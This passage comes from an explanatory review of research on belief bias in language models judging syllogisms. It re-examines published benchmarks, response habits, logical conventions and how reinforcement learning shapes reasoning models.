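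The two other models that still show clear belief bias on valid arguments after reasoning are the smallest Qwen-2.5 and the smallest Gemma-3. After reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 25 of the 87 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but only 3 of the 75 with believable ones. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B had almost no measured bias after reasoning and Qwen3-32B, the largest of its family, had the most.

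### When a model ignored the request to reason

Under two of the three step-by-step prompts, Qwen2.5-7B answered most problems without writing any reasoning first, which created an unplanned control. The researchers therefore left these runs out of a later analysis, but they included them in the averages for each model. Readers can use those averages and the standard deviations to estimate how the model did under each wording.

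| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrote out its reasoning? | Valid, believable (%) | Valid, unbelievable (%) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (average of three) | No | 99.6 | 26.4 | 0.43 |
| Main step-by-step prompt | Yes | 96.0 | 71.3 | 0.15 |
| An alternative step-by-step prompt | Mostly not | about 75 | about 2 | about 0.39 |
| The other alternative | Mostly not | about 55 | about 30 | about 0.14 |

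Under one alternative wording, the bias was almost as large as in direct answers. The model accepted about 2 of the 87 valid but unbelievable arguments, even though the prompt told it to think carefully. This suggests that writing out the reasoning reduces the bias, and that asking for reasoning does little by itself. It agrees with the earlier finding that telling Chinchilla to evaluate arguments carefully made little difference.

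The other alternative is harder to interpret. Its CE of about 0.14 is about as good as the score with real reasoning, but the model rejected many valid arguments. When a model calls most arguments invalid, believability can make less difference, so its CE falls without any improvement in its logic. The model was still biased, since it accepted about 55% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 30% of the others.

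This is weaker evidence than a planned control would provide. It comes from one small model, the wording changed along with the reasoning, and the model still wrote some reasoning on a minority of the problems.

### How precise the numbers are

The test set has few arguments for each combination of validity and believability. Qwen3-32B's 87.36% on valid but unbelievable arguments is 76 correct out of 87, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 79% to 93%. Its direct answers were correct on 78 of the 87, with an interval of about 81% to 94%. Differences of a few points between models or prompts could easily be due to chance.

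The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-32B's gap between valid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. It made one error on 75 believable conclusions and 11 on 87 unbelievable ones, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the arguments were independent. They are not fully independent, since they share 64 premise pairs and ten triples of categories. Qwen3-32B was also the exception among ten models, and some exception is likely in a group that size. But the gap was still about 10 points when averaged over the three wordings, which makes a fluke less likely.

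Some of the step-by-step scores also seem to leave out answers. Gemma3-4B's 85.53% on valid-but-unbelievable arguments cannot be a score out of 87, but it matches 65 out of 76. Most likely, the other 11 replies contained no verdict in the format the prompt required. If those 11 count as errors, the model got 65 of 87 right, compared with 63 when it answered directly, and the improvement almost disappears. For Qwen3-4B, the percentages imply that about a quarter of its replies to invalid arguments are missing, so its CE of 0.003 may understate its belief bias.

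Qwen3-4B is another reason to read the averages over three wordings with care. Under one step-by-step wording it mostly answered directly, as Qwen2.5-7B did. Its average CE is −0.164, which taken at face value would mean a bias against believable conclusions. The spread is so wide that the model must have scored close to zero on valid arguments with believable conclusions under one wording, and about 98% or more under the other two. Having only a few usable answers under that one wording would explain the near-zero score better than a reversed bias would.

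The paper gives two sets of step-by-step results for Qwen3-14B. In the main results, the model scores 92.50% on valid-but-unbelievable arguments and 96.70% overall, with a CE of 0.014. In the full results for all ten models, the corresponding figures are 97.70%, 98.47% and 0.017. The accuracies in the main results work out to a CE of 0.018, not 0.014. The model had very little bias left by either set of results, but differences of one or two hundredths in CE are too small to be meaningful.

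All of the syllogisms use the same 30 category words, arranged in simple hierarchies such as "pines, evergreens, trees". Everyone knows that pines are trees, so it is very clear which conclusions are believable. Topics on which people strongly disagree might affect a model's reasoning differently. The models were also fairly small. Poddar and colleagues found gaps of less than two points between congruent and incongruent arguments in larger models such as GLM-4.6, even with one-word answers.

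Another limitation of the Qwen-3 results is that Bertolazzi and colleagues told these models to keep their thinking concise, avoid over-explaining and reach a solution efficiently, in order to save computing time. Without this instruction, Qwen3-32B might have got the remaining arguments right, as someone who holds the near-removal view could argue. But the three smaller Qwen-3 models had the same instruction and ended with a CE of 0.017 or less, so short traces alone would not easily explain why only the largest model was affected.

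## Whether the remaining errors come from belief

Tests of belief bias count it as a sign of bias when a model rejects a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, but a model can make this error for reasons unrelated to belief. It may tend to answer "invalid" whatever the argument is about (a rejection habit), or it may follow a different convention about validity from the one used in the answer key. Either cause can raise a bias score.

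### Models that lean towards "no"

Research on yes/no questions gives some reason to expect a rejection habit. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested, though bigger and instruction-tuned models usually had less response bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In English, the models instead leaned towards "no" whether they were asked if they agreed with a statement or if they disagreed with it, so they seem to favour the word "no" rather than disagreement itself.

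*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current reasoning models still have extreme preferences for one answer, so training a model to reason does not seem to remove these preferences. Tests of belief bias usually ask for "valid" or "invalid" rather than "yes" or "no", so these findings make a habit of answering "invalid" plausible but do not establish it.

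A model that always answers "invalid" gets every valid argument wrong and every invalid one right, whether or not the conclusion is believable. Its content effect (CE) is therefore ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0, which correctly shows no belief bias. Its congruent-minus-incongruent score can be far from 0 if the test has unequal numbers of the four combinations of validity and believability.

### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

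Poddar and colleagues adapted 40 syllogisms from psychological research and wrote three more versions of each. One replaced the categories with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one reversed the order of the premises, and one did both. This gave 160 items, each labeled for validity and believability.

They tested 14 models from eight organizations, with between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters. There were four prompting strategies:

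- no solved examples
- one solved example
- four solved examples, including one in which a belief could mislead the model
- no solved examples, but an instruction to think step by step

The researchers tested each strategy at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). At the two higher temperatures, they asked each question up to ten times and took the majority verdict.

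Accuracy ranged from 51.9% for Llama 3.2 1B to 99.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twelve models did better on congruent arguments than on incongruent ones, and the average gap was 10.8 points. The gap ranged from −13.7 points for Gemma 3 27B to +46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Four of the most accurate models (GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B) had gaps under 2 points.

Poddar and colleagues chose this score partly because older measures of belief bias, which compare how often people accept different conclusions, depend on how ready people are to accept conclusions in general. But their score has the same weakness on their test, because they counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable.

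### What a model that always answers "invalid" would score

Poddar and colleagues do not give the number of items in each combination of validity and believability, but it can be worked out from their totals. The calculations from here to the end of the table of 14 models are not theirs, but use only the published figures. Of the 160 items, 76 are valid, 84 are invalid, and 38 have believable conclusions. Logic and belief agree on 82 items and conflict on 78.

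Let x be the number of valid items with believable conclusions. The other 38 − x believable conclusions belong to invalid items, which leaves 84 − (38 − x) = 46 + x invalid items with unbelievable conclusions. The 82 congruent items are the valid-believable and invalid-unbelievable ones, so x + (46 + x) = 82 and x = 18. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

Half of the 160 items use nonsense words. If each of these 80 items has the same validity as its original, 38 are valid and 42 are invalid.

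| | Believable | Unbelievable, real words | Nonsense words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 20 | 38 | 76 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 22 | 42 | 84 |

The items with real words are almost evenly balanced. Counting the nonsense items as unbelievable gives 58 valid-unbelievable items against 18 valid-believable, and 64 invalid-unbelievable against 20 invalid-believable. As a result, most congruent items are invalid and most incongruent items are valid.

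A model that always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of the 82 congruent items (78.0%) and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (25.6%). Its gap would be +52.4 points, larger than that of any of the 14 models, even though it ignored the content. Without the nonsense items, it would be right on 22 of 40 congruent items and 20 of 40 incongruent ones, a gap of +5 points.

### The case of Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking

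Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model with a gap of +28.0 points, is the most striking apparent counterexample to the claim that written reasoning nearly removes belief bias. But it seems to accept few arguments of any kind. It accepted only 42.8% of the valid arguments (its recall), and 99.2% of the arguments it accepted were valid (its precision).

Suppose that the model accepted valid arguments at the same rate whatever their content, and did the same with invalid ones. The published recall and precision are then enough to predict its gap:

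1. It accepted 42.8% of the 76 valid items, or about 32.5. The number is not whole because the figures are averages over 12 combinations of prompt and temperature.
2. Those 32.5 were 99.2% of everything it accepted, so it accepted about 0.3 of the 84 invalid items, a rate of 0.3%.
3. On congruent items, it would be right on 42.8% of the 18 valid ones (7.7) and 99.7% of the 64 invalid ones (63.8). That is 71.5 out of 82, or 87.2%.
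4. On incongruent items, it would be right on 42.8% of the 58 valid ones (24.8) and 99.7% of the 20 invalid ones (19.9). That is 44.8 out of 78, or 57.4%.
5. The gap would be 87.2 − 57.4, or about +30 points.

The reported accuracies were 86.3% and 58.3%. A habit with no regard to belief therefore predicts a slightly larger gap than the model had.

The reported figures also allow a rough estimate of its CE, about −0.03. An accuracy of 86.3% on congruent items means about 70.8 correct answers, at most 64 of them on invalid items. Since the model accepted almost no invalid items, it must have accepted about 7 of the 18 valid-believable ones (38%) and about 25.6 of the 58 other valid ones (44%).

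This estimate compares believable conclusions with all others, including nonsense ones. The model could still have treated unbelievable conclusions worse than nonsense ones, and the published totals would not show it, but the +28.0 is not evidence that it did.

### The same test on the other models

If belief plays no part, the expected gap for this set of items is 52.4 points multiplied by the difference between the share of valid arguments the model rejects and the share of invalid arguments it accepts. The table applies this formula to all 14 models, with gaps in percentage points.

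| Model | Valid rejected (%) | Invalid accepted (%) | Reported gap | Expected without belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.8 | 2.0 | +46.9 | +42.9 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 | 9.2 | +31.6 | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 57.2 | 0.3 | +28.0 | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.1 | 39.1 | +20.8 | +9.9 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 23.3 | +12.9 | +13.6 | −0.7 |
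| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 13.5 | 8.9 | +12.5 | +2.4 | +10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.4 | 0.3 | +7.9 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.5 | 2.6 | +7.5 | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 11.1 | 29.3 | −7.9 | −9.5 | +1.6 |
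| Gemma 3 27B | 6.9 | 53.9 | −13.7 | −24.6 | +10.9 |

The average expected gap is 6.9 points, nearly two thirds of the reported average of 10.8. So most of the reported gap reflects how readily models accept or reject arguments in general. Still, the reported gap is larger than the expected one in 12 of the 14 models, by around 10 points in three of them. Those models probably do have belief bias, although handling nonsense words differently could also produce a difference.

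The result for Gemma 3 27B changes the most. It favored believable conclusions once its high acceptance rate is taken into account, although its reported gap suggests the opposite bias. Gemma accepted more than half of the invalid arguments, and a model that did so without regard to belief would have a gap of −24.6. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that Gemma favored believable conclusions, with a CE of 0.182 when it answered directly.

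The tendency to answer "invalid" also distorts another of the study's results. Poddar and colleagues scored each verdict a second time against believability, and found that the best models matched it only about 52% of the time. They concluded that these models struggle to judge plausibility. But the prompt asked only about validity, and a model that judged validity perfectly would match believability only on the 82 congruent items, or 51.3%. A model that always answered "invalid" would match on 76.3%. Llama 3.2 3B came closest to that, with 73.7%, largely because it rejected nearly everything.

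### Why a reasoning model would reject so much

Other evidence suggests that Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking has no fixed habit of rejecting arguments. For *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave it thousands of syllogisms in English and Chinese, and it accepted between 99.5% and 100% of those whose validity nobody disputes. A model that habitually rejected 57% of valid arguments could not do that, so something in Poddar and colleagues' set-up probably caused the rejections.

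Some replies may have ended before the model reached a verdict, since a reasoning model can write a long trace before its answer and a length limit could cut it off. At the two higher temperatures, the published procedure returns "valid" only if "valid" replies outnumber "invalid" ones. Read literally, it would return "invalid" for any question to which no reply contained a readable verdict. Such cases would produce the pattern the model shows, with few accepted arguments and almost no wrongly accepted ones. The paper does not report how many replies lacked a verdict, so this explanation is a guess.

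The study's null result for step-by-step prompting needs similar care. Poddar and colleagues compared 6,720 pairs of verdicts from the 14 models at three temperatures, with and without the instruction to think step by step. The instruction turned 389 right answers into wrong ones and 374 wrong answers into right ones, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.61). But both prompts required a one-word answer, so a standard model that obeyed could not write any reasoning, while a reasoning model would write its trace under either prompt.

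### Arguments whose validity is disputed

A perfectly consistent model can still lose points if it uses a different standard of validity from the test. Bertolazzi and colleagues give this example of a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats." If there is at least one canine, it is both a cat and a dog, so the conclusion follows. But if there are no canines, both premises are true because there are no exceptions, even if no dog is a cat.

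The argument is valid only with existential import, the assumption that every category named in a syllogism has at least one member. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, makes this assumption. Modern logic, following the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole, does not. It reads "All canines are cats" as "if anything is a canine, it is a cat". Modern logic accepts only 15 of the 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic accepts.

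Bertolazzi and colleagues assume that all categories have members, which they state in an appendix but not in their prompts. Working through the forms shows that five of the 27 premise pairs they treat as having a valid conclusion have one only under this assumption. One of the five joins two "all" premises, as in the example about canines, and the other four join an "all" premise to a "no" premise. Since the test spreads 162 valid arguments over the 27 pairs, about 30 of them should come from these five. The true number of disputed arguments is probably higher, because the researchers chose a valid conclusion at random for each argument. From premises that prove "all A are C", they could have drawn the weaker "some A are C", which does not follow in modern logic.

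### How reasoning models treat the disputed forms

Zang and colleagues used the nine disputed forms to find out which convention models follow. They had language models propose and check 200 sets of three categories. In half, the conclusion's subject was a category with real members, and in the other half it was a category with none, like unicorns. Filling the 24 forms with these categories in English and Chinese gave 9,600 syllogisms. A model that follows the traditional convention accepts all 24 forms, and one that follows the modern convention rejects the nine disputed ones.

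In their main prompt, they first asked the model whether the three categories were empty, which could suggest the modern convention. They also ran the open models without that question, which is closer to an ordinary test of belief bias. The table shows those results for Qwen-3 models in English, with subject categories that have real members.

| Model | Undisputed forms accepted, not thinking (%) | Undisputed forms accepted, thinking (%) | Disputed forms rejected, not thinking (%) | Disputed forms rejected, thinking (%) |
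|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.3 | 100.0 | 26.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 100.0 | 20.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.1 | 99.9 | 18.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.0 | 100.0 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.9 | 100.0 | 71.3 | 76.3 |

The thinking versions accepted almost every undisputed argument. Zang and colleagues conclude that training a model to think by reinforcement learning speeds up a shift towards modern logic, while prompting a standard model to think step by step has only a small effect. The first four rows support this, but the last three are less clear because thinking moved two of the larger models towards traditional logic. Zang and colleagues noticed one such reversal, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and suggest that a model near the turning point between the two conventions can revert to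 the traditional one in a long trace.

The shift was much stronger when the prompt included the question about empty categories. Qwen3-8B rejected 29% of the disputed forms without thinking and 94% with thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected every disputed argument and accepted every undisputed one, in both languages, and its o3 came very close. Zang and colleagues point out that if a test uses traditional labels without saying so, a model that reasons this strictly would be marked wrong on every disputed argument.

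Their experiment also tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has had no training to follow instructions. In English, it rejected 79% of the disputed forms but also 79% of the undisputed ones, so it was not applying the modern convention. Zang and colleagues attribute such results to a general tendency to reject.

### How a principled rejection could look like bias

Rejecting disputed forms on principle doesn't by itself raise CE. If these forms are equally common among believable and unbelievable valid arguments, the model loses the same share of points on both.

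CE rises if the disputed forms are more common among the unbelievable arguments. Suppose a test has 100 valid arguments with believable conclusions, 10 of them disputed, and 100 with unbelievable conclusions, 30 of them disputed. A model that applied modern logic perfectly would score 90% on the first group, 70% on the second and 100% on invalid arguments. Its CE would be 0.10, even though belief had no effect on its verdicts. The problem is worse for a test made up only of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, like the Japanese benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, because any rejection on such a test looks like belief bias, even if it has another cause.

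Content may also affect which convention a model applies. Bertolazzi and colleagues give this example of a valid argument with a believable conclusion: "All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Therefore some dogs are canines." It has the same form as the argument about canines and cats. Everyone knows that labradors exist, so a model may implicitly make the missing assumption that they do. In the argument about canines and cats, a model that takes into account that no dog is a cat can make both premises true only by assuming that there are no canines, in which case the conclusion does not hold.

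A model that accepted the first argument and rejected the second would look biased, but whether it is depends on what the term should cover. Believability influences its verdicts, yet each verdict is correct under one of the two conventions, so this failure differs from accepting a fallacy because its conclusion is true.

Zang and colleagues found that content can have a very large effect of this kind. With their main prompt in English, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 97% of the disputed arguments when the subject category had real members, but only 4% when it had none. This is surprising because an empty category is what makes these arguments fail. Zang and colleagues suggest that a counterexample is harder to imagine without concrete instances, and take the result as a sign that world knowledge leaks into formal reasoning.

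Neither team has tested whether disputed forms account for any measured belief bias. Zang and colleagues did not compare believable with unbelievable conclusions, and Bertolazzi and colleagues did not report the disputed forms separately. Comparing some of their results suggests that the effect is small. In Zang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B rejected 66% of the disputed forms when thinking. At that rate, it would have rejected about 20 of the roughly 30 in Bertolazzi and colleagues' test, but after step-by-step reasoning it rejected only 7 of the roughly 160 valid arguments there. The familiar categories, or the instruction to think concisely, may have led it to accept the disputed forms, as traditional logic does.

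Qwen3-32B rejected 12 valid arguments after reasoning, and 11 of them had unbelievable conclusions. Disputed forms could still have contributed to these errors, but a convention applied regardless of content would have split the rejections more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions, unless the disputed forms happened to occur mostly with unbelievable ones.

### Controls that separate belief from the other causes

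The most direct control is to test the same argument with nonsense words in place of the real terms. If a model rejects a valid argument about reptiles and flowers, and also rejects the same argument about blargs and zimons, belief is unlikely to be the reason. Belief bias should make a model accept believable conclusions more often than nonsense ones, and unbelievable conclusions less often. Testing this requires keeping the nonsense items in a separate group from the unbelievable ones. Agreement between the real and nonsense versions doesn't show that a model reasons correctly. Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek V3.1 each gave the same verdict on both versions of a syllogism 92.1% of the time, but Llama's overall accuracy was 59%, against 96% for DeepSeek. Llama was consistent mainly because it rejected nearly everything.

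A test also needs all four combinations of validity and believability, preferably in equal numbers, with accuracy for each. If the numbers have to be unequal, CE is safer than the congruent-minus-incongruent score. The test should also report accuracy on valid and invalid arguments separately, because a strong habit of giving one answer can hide belief bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* deals with this by scoring each model on the worse of its two accuracies, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 0. Asking half of the questions in reverse ("Is this argument invalid?") would show whether a model prefers a particular word, as the results of *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* suggest it might.

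Researchers can easily control for existential import by using only the 15 forms that are valid under both conventions, or by telling the model that every category has at least one member. The second option keeps more forms but adds an instruction that the model has to apply while it reasons.

Finally, researchers need to report how many replies were cut off or contained no readable verdict, and how they scored them. For the smallest base Gemma model that Zang and colleagues tested, overall accuracy in English is only about half of what its accuracy on the two groups of forms implies, most likely because nearly half of its replies had no usable verdict. Such replies matter most for reasoning models, because the hardest arguments may produce the longest traces. Leaving them out makes a model look better than it is, while counting them as "invalid" makes it appear to have a bias toward rejecting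 arguments that it may not have.

Neither Poddar and colleagues nor Bertolazzi and colleagues meet all of these conditions. Poddar and colleagues pool their nonsense items with the unbelievable ones, and Bertolazzi and colleagues have no nonsense items and include disputed forms. Both teams have published their code, and much of the work would only require sorting answers differently. For Qwen3-32B, for example, it would be enough to look up the forms of its 12 rejected arguments.

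## Training to reason versus reasoning at answer time

If a reasoning model shows less belief bias than a standard model, the cause could be its training by reinforcement learning or the long trace it writes before each answer. If the training matters most, the reasoning model should be less biased even with its reasoning switched off. If the writing matters most, switching it off should remove the benefit, and a standard model should gain about as much from a prompt that asks for reasoning. Many comparisons can't separate the two causes because the standard model is also older than the reasoning model.

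### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that learned to use a chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its performance improved with more training and with more time to think when answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the standard model GPT-4o. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI computed the reward.

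The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had received no instruction tuning. DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, which also included training on example responses. Each step of R1-Zero's training worked as follows:

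1. The model received a question with a checkable answer and wrote 16 responses to it, each with a trace and a final answer.
2. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran tests if the answer was computer code. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did putting the trace and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compared each response's reward with the average for the group.
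4. The training algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. During training, its accuracy on an olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

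The comparison in step 3 uses a simple formula. If r is the reward for one response, its group-relative reward is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Format rewards cancel out if all eight earn them.) The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards the two correct responses and weakly away from the six wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

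### What the reward can and cannot teach

The reward depends on the final answer and not on whether the steps are sound, so a trace with a fallacy in the middle gets the same reward as a correct proof if both end in the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this reward because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Bad reasoning will often reach the right answer to a question about validity, because there are only two possible answers. This matters less for mathematics problems with numerical answers, which are hard to get right by accident.

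There is still good reason to expect this training to reduce belief bias. In mathematics and programming, a model has to work from the conditions in the question, and knowledge of what is usually true helps little. Practice on such problems should strengthen the habits that a syllogism requires, such as tracking definitions and checking cases. Guo and colleagues also observed more reflection and exploration of alternatives in the traces as training went on. Searching for alternatives is how a reasoner finds a counterexample to an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

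But the same reward can also teach a model to rely on believability. Suppose four of the eight responses to a syllogism follow the logic and the other four follow belief. One of the four that follow the logic makes a mistake and gives the wrong verdict. The table shows the average group-relative reward for each kind of response in this invented example.

| | Responses that follow the logic | Responses that follow belief |
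|---|---|---|
| **Logic and belief agree** | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| **Logic and belief conflict** | +0.77 | −0.77 |

When logic and belief agree, all four responses that follow belief are correct and the only error comes from a response that tried to reason, so training favors the shortcut of following belief. When logic and belief conflict, training favors reasoning, about twice as strongly as it favors the shortcut when they agree. Overall, training would favor the shortcut only if the questions included more than about two cases of agreement for every case of conflict. Cases of agreement may well be more common than that. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggested that most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, and questions taken from such text would have the same imbalance. The shortcut would lose its advantage in cases of agreement once the model stopped making reasoning errors,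 since all eight responses would then be correct.

DeepSeek's training questions give some support to both expectations. The preprint lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. In the science questions, the model has to choose the most scientifically accurate option, so the reward favors knowing what is true. The logic problems include puzzles that depend only on stated constraints, but also "knowledge-intensive questions". The description doesn't mention syllogisms or how often logic and common belief conflict in the questions.

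### A Japanese test of valid-but-unbelievable arguments

Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, BIS Reasoning 1.0, consists entirely of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Its 5,000 Japanese syllogisms cover 46 subjects, from animals and food to law and emotion. The annotators were native or advanced speakers of Japanese, and the researchers reviewed the items for valid structure and clear language.

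The main prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the conclusion follows logically from the premises, and neither required nor prohibited an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues extracted most of the verdicts with a program that looked for set patterns, and used Qwen3-32B to interpret replies that were too long for the program. They also tested the models on more than 300 problems whose content conflicts with common beliefs, taken from NeuBAROCO, the older set that Ozeki and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

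| Model | BIS Reasoning 1.0 | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 99.72 | 91.92 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 99.58 | 94.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 99.12 | 97.60 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 98.84 | 91.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.56 | 89.52 |
| llm-jp-3.1-13b-instruct4 | 84.66 | 73.65 |
| GPT-4o | 79.54 | 94.01 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum effort | 69.22 | 73.05 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 59.48 | 67.66 |
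| stockmark-13b | 55.90 | 60.48 |
| llm-jp-3-13b | 34.78 | 36.52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.34 | 78.44 |
| llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3 | 11.06 | 22.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.18 | 61.07 |

The reasoning models did best, and the two Claude models from early 2024 were among the worst. The llm-jp and stockmark models specialize in Japanese but still made errors.

GPT-5-nano provides the clearest evidence that reasoning at answer time matters. With the same problems and the same prompt, it got 1,539 of the 5,000 problems wrong at minimum reasoning effort and 58 wrong at medium effort. Its accuracy on NeuBAROCO also rose by 18 points. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason, but the training helped little on these problems when the model had almost no room to write.

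Qwen3-32B gives a different result. On the 5,000 problems, it made 21 errors with thinking off and 44 with thinking on. On NeuBAROCO, thinking helped a little: the percentages imply 20 errors without thinking and 8 with it, out of 334 problems. The effects of reasoning training may have carried over to the model's direct answers, or it may still have written out some reasoning with thinking off, since the prompt allowed an explanation. The problems may also have been too easy to show a difference. In the English test by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the same model wrongly rejected about one in ten valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, with or without written reasoning.

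### What prompts recovered in GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a standard model, got about 1,020 of the problems wrong. Nguyen and colleagues took 100 of them and tried again with five prompts.

| Prompt | What it asked for | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Analyze the premises, then their relationship, then the conclusion, and write out the process | 87 |
| Focus on logic | Judge strictly by logic, with a warning that the problem may conflict with belief; answer only "yes" or "no" | 76 |
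| Polite | The basic question in very polite language | 65 |
| Basic | The original question | 5 |
| Casual | The question in casual language | 3 |

The original prompt recovered only 5 of the 100, so random variation between attempts explains little of the improvement. If chain-of-thought prompting fixed 87% of all of GPT-4o's errors and caused no new ones, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 97%, close to the reasoning models' scores. That would suggest a standard model can get most of the benefit of reasoning training just by writing out its reasoning.

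However, the polite prompt recovered 65 without any instruction to reason, and the logic prompt recovered 76 even though it ruled out written reasoning. Much of the improvement may therefore come from wording that made GPT-4o more willing to say "yes". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that polite language may encourage more careful thought, but the experiment does not test this. They found the same pattern, with smaller differences, when they repeated the experiment with English prompts. Testing the prompts on problems that GPT-4o had originally got right would have shown whether they also caused new errors.

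### Why "yes" is always the right answer

Every syllogism in BIS Reasoning 1.0 is valid, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The benchmark can test whether a model rejects valid arguments, but not whether it accepts invalid ones because their conclusions are believable. It also has no believable arguments for comparison, so it cannot be used to calculate a content effect (CE). A score of 99% therefore does not establish that a model is free of belief bias.

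Low scores are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues say that the weaker models often favor conclusions that are "believable but invalid", but the benchmark contains only valid arguments. A model that tends to reject arguments, or that applies a stricter standard of validity, can therefore seem to be rejecting conclusions because it finds them unbelievable. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the earlier Japanese models often wrote about the factual problems with a premise until they ran out of space, without reaching a verdict. Such replies probably explain part of llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3's score of 11%.

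A habit of rejecting conclusions might also explain the Claude results. Claude 3 Opus scored 7% on BIS Reasoning 1.0 but 61% on NeuBAROCO, a difference that Nguyen and colleagues found surprising. "No" is always wrong on BIS Reasoning 1.0, but some of the unbelievable problems in NeuBAROCO have conclusions that do not follow. If the test included many of those, a model that said "no" to almost everything would score far higher on NeuBAROCO.

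### Differences between models other than reasoning

The gap between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-5-mini fits Nguyen and colleagues' view that optimization for reasoning explains success on the benchmark, but the two models also differ in age, training text and probably size. OpenAI has not published enough about them to separate these factors. The training text of newer models may also contain more logic exercises, including published tests of belief bias.

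Two Japanese llm-jp models, each with 13 billion parameters, scored 11.06% and 84.66%. Nguyen and colleagues suppose that the developers of the newer, higher-scoring model put more emphasis on reasoning when they fine-tuned it, but they don't describe it as a model that writes a long trace. A change in training can apparently raise the score by more than 70 points without any change in size. But "yes" is always the right answer on this test, so making a model more willing to agree would also raise its score.

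In the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues, most Qwen-3 models were less biased than Qwen-2.5 models even when answering directly, which would fit a lasting effect of reasoning training. But the two families were also trained on different text, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible. Clearer evidence that training can reduce the bias without written reasoning at answer time comes from LLaMA-3 8B, which solved nearly all valid problems with unbelievable conclusions after supervised training on syllogisms with nonsense words. That training used the task itself, though, while a reasoning model has to transfer what it learned from mathematics and programming.

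### Thinking on and thinking off in nearby tasks

Some models let the user turn thinking on or off, or set the level of effort. Comparing the same model across these settings keeps its training, size and age constant. The comparison shows what reasoning at answer time adds to a model already trained to reason, but not what that training contributed. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison on tasks related to belief bias.

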